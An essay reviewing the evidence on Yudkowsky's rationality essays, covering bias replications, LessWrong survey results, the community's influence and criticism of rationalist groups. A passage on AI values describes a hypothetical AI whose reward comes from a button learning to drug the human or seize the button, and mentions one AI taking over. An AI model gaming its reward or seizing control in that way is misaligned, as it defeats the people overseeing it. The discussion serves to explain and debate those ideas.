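The conjunction fallacy is the mistake people made about the tennis player, judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example, 85% of students thought that Linda, a former student activist, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Critics said that they had misunderstood the question, perhaps reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Yudkowsky answered with an experiment that leaves less room for this. Students could bet on any of three sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Two of the three were:

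- red, green, red, red, red
- green, red, green, red, red, red

The second sequence contains the first, so it can't be more likely, but 65% of the students bet on it with real money at stake.

The conjunction effect persists, but its size varies a great deal. When the economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin repeated the Linda problem in 2010, 58% of people working alone got it wrong. That fell to 33% when a correct answer earned a small payment, and to 26% when people discussed the problem in threes without payment. Discussion reduced errors at least as much as payment did, but most of Yudkowsky's procedures are for one person working alone.

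Anchoring is the influence of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of UN members were African. The median answer was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues tested 13 effects on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and found an even stronger anchoring effect than the anchoring study they repeated. But the effect depends on people having to compare the number with the thing they are estimating. Numbers that just appear in the background seem to have little or no effect.

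In Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they can test other sets of three before stating the rule. Most guess something like "numbers that go up by two" and try sets such as 8, 10, 12. The rule is any three numbers in ascending order, so every such set fits and they don't discover their mistake. Only 6 of Wason's 29 students got the rule right on their first attempt, and researchers have found similar failures many times since.

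Researchers disagree about what people's failures on Wason's 2-4-6 task mean. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing examples one expects to fit is often a good strategy. It can't work in this task because the true rule is broader than the guess, so every example that fits the guess also fits the rule. Yudkowsky called the error "positive bias" and distinguished it from the wish to protect a favourite belief, so his account needs little revision in light of their argument.

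Social priming has fared much worse. In a 1996 experiment, students who unscrambled sentences containing words about old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with automatic timing and found no effect, unless the experimenters expected one and timed the students by hand. Klein's project also found no evidence that glimpses of a flag or of money changed people's opinions. Yudkowsky's "Priming and Contamination" begins with a different and well-established effect, that people recognise the word "drink" faster after seeing "water". The failed replications remove some of the support for his advice to beware of stray influences, but the theory of belief doesn't depend on social priming.

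### Whether training reduces bias

Teaching people about a real bias may not reduce it. The best evidence that teaching can help comes from two 2015 experiments by Carey Morewedge and colleagues, which compared a half-hour video with a computer game that let people make biased decisions and then gave them personal feedback. The experiments covered six biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. The game cut bias by at least 32% immediately and 24% two or more months later. The video cut it by about 19% at both points.

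Those tests closely resembled the training. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge therefore tested whether the training affected students' decisions in a business-school case that they didn't connect with it. The case was modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and the tempting choice required ignoring evidence against it. Students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to make that choice than those who hadn't. In a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence, less than an hour of training in base rates and similar methods improved accuracy by 6% to 11%.

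Few researchers have checked whether these gains carry over to other kinds of decision. A 2021 review by Hans Korteling and colleagues found only one study with signs that they did. The trials also tested short courses rather than hundreds of essays. Nobody appears to have assigned people at random to read the Sequences, so the only figures on the essays' effects come from people who chose to read them.

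### The 2012 test of LessWrong readers

In 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, added five bias questions to LessWrong's annual survey. About 1,100 people answered at least one. In the first question, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is single. Respondents had to say whether a married person was looking at an unmarried person. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes either way, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her.

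CFAR ranked respondents by a combined measure of their involvement in LessWrong: how much of the Sequences they had read, their years in the community, their use of the site, their score from other users' votes, and whether they attended meetups. The table shows the share who chose the less biased answer to the four questions that had one.

| Question | Original study | Least involved third | Most involved third |
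|---|---|---|---|
| Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Which hospital has more days when over 60% of births are girls, one with 45 births a day or one with 15? (The smaller) | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| $55 today or $75 in 60 days? (The $75) | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Which migraine drug, when one option is a decoy? | no figure | 44% | 57% |

The migraine question is the weakest measure of bias. Drug A prevented 70 headaches a year for $350, drug B prevented 50 for $100, and drug C prevented 40 for $100. Drug C was included to make B look better, so CFAR counted A as the less biased choice. But a patient on a low income might sensibly choose B, and nobody answered a version without C for comparison.

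Reading the Sequences, like general involvement, was associated with less biased answers. The 302 people who had read nearly all the Sequences gave the less biased answer 75% of the time across the four questions, compared with 57% for the 89 who had never heard of them. People who had read part of them mostly fell in between.

The results for anchoring were different. Respondents drew a random number up to 999 and then estimated the height of the tallest redwood in feet. Among Americans, each increase of 100 in the random number raised the estimate by 14 feet. Earlier studies had found effects of 28 to 55 feet, so the group as a whole was less biased than people in those studies, but the most involved third did no better than the least involved. The effect was 17 feet for the most involved and 9 feet for the least, though chance could explain the difference.

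### Why readers did better

Intelligence is the obvious alternative explanation for the gap between the most and least involved, so CFAR controlled for it with self-reported test scores. The gap shrank only from 27 points to 24 on the married-person question, and from 18 to 16 on the hospital question. But many people didn't give scores, and those who did relied on memory, so the control can't remove the whole influence of intelligence. It also doesn't account for curiosity, mathematical training or a taste for puzzles.

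These differences between people who join and people who don't are a selection effect, which the table suggests is large. On the hospital question, the least involved third were 53 points ahead of the original subjects, and the most involved were only 18 points further ahead, so most of the advantage was present in people with little exposure to LessWrong. Learning could explain more of the advantage on the married-person question, where 27 of the 45 points separate the two LessWrong groups. But people who enjoy that kind of problem may also be more likely to finish the Sequences.

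Effort could also matter, because nobody timed the survey and committed members may have thought harder. One reader checked this by counting the questions people left blank. Those who got the married-person question right skipped 16.7 questions on average and the others skipped 17.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But blank answers are a crude measure of effort, because a person can fill in every box without thinking.

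It is harder to rule out that respondents did better because they already knew the questions. CFAR preferred biases that LessWrong hadn't discussed in detail, but the hospital problem appears in one of the most famous papers by Tversky and Kahneman, whom Yudkowsky cites often. One respondent also thought they had seen the married-person question on the site. However, anchoring was probably the easiest trick to recognise, and respondents who were more involved in the community were no better at resisting it. This fits the idea that they had learned only to solve problems that can be worked through step by step. A person can solve the married-person problem by going through the cases, but has no similar procedure for working out how far a random number has shifted their guess.

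These results might have little to do with how people reason in ordinary life. A member who had met many others through LessWrong wrote that some were impressively rational in practice, but about as many were blind to their own motivated reasoning. The member expected the second group to do very well on the test.

### The later surveys

The 2024 survey had only 279 respondents, and its organiser described the tests as a fishing expedition. To test for the conjunction fallacy, he divided people by whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month. One group estimated the chance of tariffs under President Trump and, separately, the chance of cuts by his Department of Government Efficiency. The other group estimated the chance that both would happen.

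| Average estimate | Tariffs | Cuts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 36% | 23% | 26% |
| Had read nearly all the Sequences | 36% | 23% | 19% |

On average, the whole sample committed the fallacy by rating both events together as more likely than the cuts alone. Those who had read nearly all of the Sequences avoided it, but gaps of three or four points are about what chance produces in groups this small. Everyone else gave averages of roughly 30% for both events and 23% for the cuts, a wider and more interesting gap. This is still one comparison among many, and people who had spent over five years in the community also committed the fallacy, with averages of 22% for both events and 17% for the cuts.

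The organiser also scored forecasts from the 2023 survey, on subjects such as the Dow Jones index and the release of GPT-5. He used the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability a person gives and what happens, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 80 people who answered every question averaged 0.213, and the 35 of them who had read nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212. The best forecaster had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst had read nearly all of them. Each person answered only about half a dozen questions, so the scores are weak evidence of anyone's calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often a person is right. They show no sign of a large benefit from reading the Sequences.

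A last test checked whether respondents' values were consistent. They valued LessWrong in dollars, dollars in IQ points, IQ points in the use of AI chatbots, and chatbots in LessWrong. If someone's values were consistent, converting an amount through all four answers would return the original amount. The typical respondent was off by a factor of 33, and the typical respondent who had read nearly all of the Sequences was off by a factor of 38. Some of this inconsistency comes from the questions, which used different periods and amounts.

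The organiser planned to fix the wording for the next survey. *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* lists the tests he was considering, including another conjunction problem, more forecasts and a measure of conformity. The census opened in December 2025, but LessWrong's *Surveys* page still had no results from it in June 2026.

### Yudkowsky's own verdict

In the preface to *Rationality*, Yudkowsky lists five large mistakes he made in the essays. The worst was not realising that working out how to practise this way of thinking is harder than understanding the theory. He had explained at great length how the mind goes wrong but had given readers few exercises for doing better. His second mistake was choosing big, abstract problems as examples, such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. This made practice harder, because people get few chances to try a skill on such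 problems. He also thought he had written too much about belief and too little about action, and had organised the material badly.

The training experiments support the first of these criticisms, because the game, which included practice and feedback, reduced bias more than the video did. Yudkowsky said CFAR was working on the problem.

His fifth mistake was to call ideas stupid when they seemed stupid to him. He still thought ridicule sometimes wakes people up, but he had come to worry more about communities where members routinely mock unpopular views. He wrote that the project as a whole had helped a surprising number of people, although it "didn't work reliably."

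## How the essays shaped the rationalist community

Most of the figures on the essays' influence come from LessWrong's own surveys, which reach only the people who choose to answer them.

### Who read them

| Survey | Respondents | Had read nearly all the Sequences | Found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 253 (23%) | 18% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 306 (25%) | 22% |
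| 2023 | 558 | 211 (38%) | 29% |
| 2024 | 279 | 111 (41%) | 22% |

The share of respondents who had read nearly all the Sequences rose from 23% to 41%, but their number fell by more than half. These figures don't show whether readership grew or shrank, because the kind of person who answers has changed. The organiser publicised the 2024 survey less than the one before, and 52% of those who took it had taken an earlier one, up from 31% in 2023. A poorly advertised survey mostly reaches committed members, who are the most likely to have finished the essays. Respondents in 2024 had also had longer to read them, as the typical respondent had been in the community for five years, up from two in 2012. None of the surveys counts people who read the 2015 book and never visited the site.

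The novel is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky published free online between 2010 and 2015. In it, Harry learns science before he goes to Hogwarts and tries to work out magic by experiment. Almost ten years after the last chapter, it was still the largest source of referrals, ahead of Scott Alexander's blogs at 17%. According to Alexander's *2012 Survey Results*, 56% of respondents had read every chapter published by then, more than twice the share who had read nearly all the Sequences. Some of what looks like the essays' influence must therefore have come through the novel.

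### Shared words and habits

The write-up of the 2024 survey itself illustrates the vocabulary. When its organiser doubts a result, he writes "I defy the data", the title of a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. He says he is no "beisutsukai", without explaining that the term refers to masters of Bayesian reasoning in Yudkowsky's short stories. Before he reports whether people who had read the Sequences reasoned better, he asks readers to contemplate the litany of Tarski.

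Members recite the litany of Tarski, named after the logician Alfred Tarski, to prepare for unwelcome news. They say they want to believe that a box contains a diamond if it does, and that it doesn't if it doesn't. The litany of Gendlin, from the psychologist Eugene Gendlin, begins "What is true is already so" and adds that people can face the truth because they are already living with it. Survey respondents often gave both as favourite quotations, though the organiser didn't count them.

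In the survey mentioned earlier, 53% of respondents said they were very comfortable with noticing their own confusion, 21% with calibration, and 14% with goal-factoring, a workshop technique for working out which aims an activity serves. Noticing confusion is a single mental act, while the other two habits take practice, so the gap may reflect difficulty as much as the essays' reach.

Every survey asks members to put percentages on God, aliens and the survival of civilisation, and most do, but their percentages haven't always been well calibrated. In 2011 respondents guessed when Newton published his *Principia* and were slightly underconfident. They gave themselves a 34% chance of being close, and 42% were. The next year they guessed when Thomas Bayes was born, and those who were about 50% sure were right only 17% of the time. Long-standing members did just as badly, and Alexander asked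 what they were all doing there if they hadn't even learned to judge their own confidence. I think he was too gloomy, because one misleading clue can fool everyone who answers the same question, and Bayes's ideas feel more modern than he was.

The norm against partisan argument goes back to "Politics Is the Mind-Killer" (2007). In it, Yudkowsky complained that a standard logic example, which asks whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, would annoy the Republicans in the class and distract everyone else. He was advising people on how to teach reasoning, not telling them to ignore politics, and rationalists haven't ignored it. In 2024, 78% of survey respondents had voted in their country's last major election.

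### Where members disagreed with him

Yudkowsky said that the many-worlds interpretation wins outright. Survey respondents were much less sure, giving it an average probability of 56.5% in 2011, 51.6% in 2012 and 48.5% in 2024. The essays may still have raised their estimates, because in both 2011 and 2012, respondents who had been in the community longer found many-worlds more likely. Knowing the physics made little difference. In 2012, the 15% who said they could solve the Schrödinger equation gave many-worlds 54%, and the rest gave it 51%.

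Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse to torture one person for fifty years or to put a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. He thought the specks were worse, because the tiny harms add up. In a 2012 survey of the community, 37% of respondents preferred the specks and 22% the torture, although 62% called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

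Most respondents agreed with Yudkowsky about Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, as would 61% of respondents, while 7% would take both, the answer philosophers tend to favour.

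Cryonics is harder to classify. Yudkowsky has urged people to arrange to have their bodies frozen at death in the hope of revival. Only 4% of respondents had signed up in 2012 and 5% in 2024, but even 4% is a very high rate for any group, since only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up. Overall, members seem to have taken his unusual questions seriously without always accepting his answers.

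### Workshops, charity and reading groups

Of the community's organisations, CFAR most directly continues the essays. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and others set it up in 2012 to turn the theory into skills that people could practise. In 2016 Salamon announced that it would focus on people who might help with the risks of AI, which brought it close to Yudkowsky's original reason for teaching rationality.

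Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), reports that CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and kept the ones that seemed to leave workshop participants happier and better off. That is a sensible way to design a workshop, but it doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. In the 2024 survey, 37% of respondents who had attended a CFAR class or workshop were very comfortable with goal-factoring, compared with 11% of other respondents. But only 19 respondents had attended, and they may already have been keener on such techniques.

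People other than Yudkowsky founded effective altruism, the movement to find the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. The charity evaluator GiveWell started in 2007, and philosophers at Oxford founded Giving What We Can in 2009. But some of the movement's members took their arguments from the Sequences. In "Scope Insensitivity", Yudkowsky describes a study in which people said they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If feelings respond so little to numbers, donors have to do the arithmetic deliberately. In a 2009 essay, he advised people to buy warm feelings and good results separately, because one donation is rarely the best way to get both.

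In 2024, 26% of LessWrong survey respondents considered themselves effective altruists and another 31% said "sorta". The overlap doesn't show which community influenced the other. Only 5% of respondents had found LessWrong through an effective altruism site, so most of those who identified with effective altruism, even partly, probably found it another way.

Members also kept the essays in circulation. In 2011 they began reposting them one at a time for new discussion, and in 2015 a reading group went through the new book sequence by sequence. By 2024, 35% of survey respondents had been to a LessWrong meetup and 13% had found a job or an employee through the community. These social and professional ties give people reasons to stay that have little to do with the ideas in the essays.

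### The argument about AI

Yudkowsky makes his best-known argument about AI values in two essays. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that changes the odds of future events by resetting time when an outcome it is set to avoid occurs. In the essay's example, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't rescue her yourself because you are in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. It produces a future in which the gas main explodes and throws her body clear.

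You could add to the wish that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries. Each new condition leaves out something else you care about. A short restatement, *value is complex and fragile*, makes the same point with the example of baking a cake. People don't have to tell the cook not to use squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas, because the cook already shares most of their values. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the device shares those values too.

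The pump's behaviour follows from the same arithmetic as the mammogram problem. If r(x) is the chance that it resets time after outcome x, then

$$P(x\mid\text{no reset})\propto P(x)\,\bigl(1-r(x)\bigr)$$

One reader objected to the story by comparing probabilities. Suppose a firefighter has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her out, and the chance of a helpful explosion is 1 in a million. The rescue starts out 10,000 times as likely. If the pump accepts every explosion and only 1% of rescues, a rescue is still 100 times as likely. So the story goes wrong only if the pump very strongly favors the extreme result. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor later developed a similar idea into "quantilizers", systems that choose at random among the better ordinary actions instead of searching for the very best one. This makes them safer, but less useful when every ordinary action would fail.

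*Value is Fragile* (2009) extends the argument to the whole future. Yudkowsky says that a future that didn't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth, even if it kept most of them. He has compared this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't reach a person who is 90% similar to the one intended. Without boredom, for example, a civilisation might replay its single best experience for ever. In a companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would do the most harm.

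He also writes that this claim relies on more of his earlier essays than any other, and the book's order shows how. Part II describes how admirers of an idea come to credit it with every virtue, which helps to explain why someone might think a single moral principle would be enough for an AI. Part III describes biologists who expected evolution to make animals limit their breeding for the good of the group, a solution the biologists would have liked themselves. When an experimenter selected groups of beetles for small populations, the beetles ate one another's eggs and young. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* comes soon after, and *Value is Fragile* near the end of part V. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a reader's account of that part, says Yudkowsky had to write the earlier sequences before he could make the point.

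The preparation removes the assumption that a clever machine would naturally want what people want, but it can't establish what kind of machine people will build or whether one system will end up in control. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* argued that competition would keep traits like curiosity alive, and that Yudkowsky's conclusion fully applies only if one AI quickly takes over.

Language models raise another doubt, since they can already recognize that nobody wants their mother blown out of a building. Yudkowsky answers that the essay is about how much has to get inside the AI, and that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it. If its reward came from a human pressing a button, it might learn to drug the human or seize the button. I think the distinction is right. But the pump story mostly illustrates how hard it is to write values down, and developers now try to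 train them in, so the story does less to settle the present dispute.

### Did the essays make people worry about AI?

The essays didn't produce instant agreement about the danger of AI. In a 2011 survey of the community, 39% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, but only 17% picked unfriendly AI as the catastrophe they feared most, slightly fewer than picked a bioengineered pandemic. One commenter wondered whether Yudkowsky's institute had explained itself badly, and another replied that everyone would have called it groupthink if 83% had chosen AI.

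Concern about AI is much more visible now. In 2024, 24% of respondents considered themselves part of the AI alignment community, and another 29% said "sorta". The share who worked in AI or studied it rose from 4% in 2011 to 15% in 2024. AI changed so much in those years that the essays can't explain all of the increase.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue exactly the purpose people gave it and not the one they meant, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom did much more to build a field around that concern.

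Futures Garden's *Rationalists* (2026), a hostile primer, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all trace their ideas to the rationalist movement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, supported part of this claim in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky did not want this effect. Altman's account is also evidence of Yudkowsky's personal influence more than the essays', because Yudkowsky was making the same case at conferences and in private.

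*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety field by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They saw a risk that everyone would come to think alike. Shared essays make it easier for people to work together but can also make it harder for outsiders to be heard.

### Praise and complaints

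Scott Alexander, an early admirer of Yudkowsky's essays, was also an early sceptic. In "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great" (April 2009), he wrote that the essays had given him countless benefits in clarity of mind and almost no practical ones. He asked what such training adds for people who are already educated and sensible. He pointed out that successful people in history had rarely made a formal study of rationality, and he suspected that weak willpower held his readers back more than bad reasoning did. Later bias tests and forecasts have given little reason to think he was wrong.

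Respondents to a 2012 survey of LessWrong users described the site in 140 characters. One wrote that it "contains the great Sequences, some of Luke's posts, and very little else", and another called it "one of the few sane places on Earth". Others, who liked the site enough to fill in a long survey about it, wrote "EY cult" and "Still wrong".

"Luke" was Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI. In 2011 he told members that much of Yudkowsky's philosophy resembled the work of Quine and his successors, and that they could learn from that work. His point is the fairest form of the complaint about academic philosophy. Yudkowsky often reached respectable positions independently, but readers who knew only his version couldn't tell which parts were original or what the standard objections were. The length of the essays makes this worse, since someone who has just read 600,000 words by Yudkowsky may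 not want to read his critics too.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, host Spencer Greenberg suggested that people call a group cult-like once it has three or four of the traits they associate with cults, such as unusual shared beliefs and a charismatic leader. The rationalist community has at least some of these traits, but its members did not always defer to Yudkowsky. In the survey, they disagreed with him about torture, many-worlds and the most likely catastrophe.

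### Brennan on what the Sequences promise

Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with small groups on the edges of the community that had gone wrong. One group, the Zizians, has been linked to six violent deaths. At another, Leverage Research, some researchers came to believe in demons. Brennan partly blames the Sequences' implicit promise that there is an art of thinking better, that its teachers have worked it out, and that anyone who learns it can solve their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future.

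Some of this is in the text. In Yudkowsky's story "Class Project" (2008), a teacher gives his students a month to work out quantum gravity and scorns one who hopes only to do as well as Einstein. A lonely, clever nineteen-year-old could easily take that as a promise. But Yudkowsky does not claim that the art is finished. In the book's last essay, "Go Forth and Create the Art!", he says he has developed only the part he needed for his own work, and asks readers to develop the rest. He also wrote a series of essays on cults, including "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", which argues that any group with a noble aim will become cultish unless its members keep resisting.

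Brennan adds that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running a cult and has kept his distance from community-building. Yudkowsky did found LessWrong and write a series on how rationalists should organise, but he left most of the later organising to others.

It is harder to say how much the promise explains. The interviewees mostly blamed ideas that their groups had added, such as the Zizians' belief that one should always escalate when threatened, or Leverage's home-made theory of psychology. Results also differed among people with similar hopes. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he believed that the future depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. He did, and now works as a programmer and gives to charity. Within Leverage, the teams with a practical project, such as a cryptocurrency, did better than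 those that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds.

The essays probably helped to bring vulnerable and ambitious people together, but what happened to them next depended much more on the group they found than on the essays. Jessica Taylor, who knew people in both circles, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust the usual experts may still "outsource their thinking to others". Ten interviews aren't enough to show whether this happens more often among rationalists than in other subcultures. One interviewee thought rationalists were no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction was more interesting.

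Replies to Brennan's essay were partly about who had written it. In a discussion thread, *Why are there so many rationalist cults?*, one reader praised the essay's original research and said it had already dealt with most of the objections. Another said that its publisher, Asterisk, is close to being a rationalist magazine, and thought this was why the essay was fair. The journalist Ian Leslie, in The Ruffian, accepted Brennan's point that the Zizians were not a wholly isolated case, but noted that most rationalists are appalled by them.

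Brennan ends by suggesting that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", things such as murder that a person shouldn't do even when they have a very good argument for it. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay with that title is in the book.
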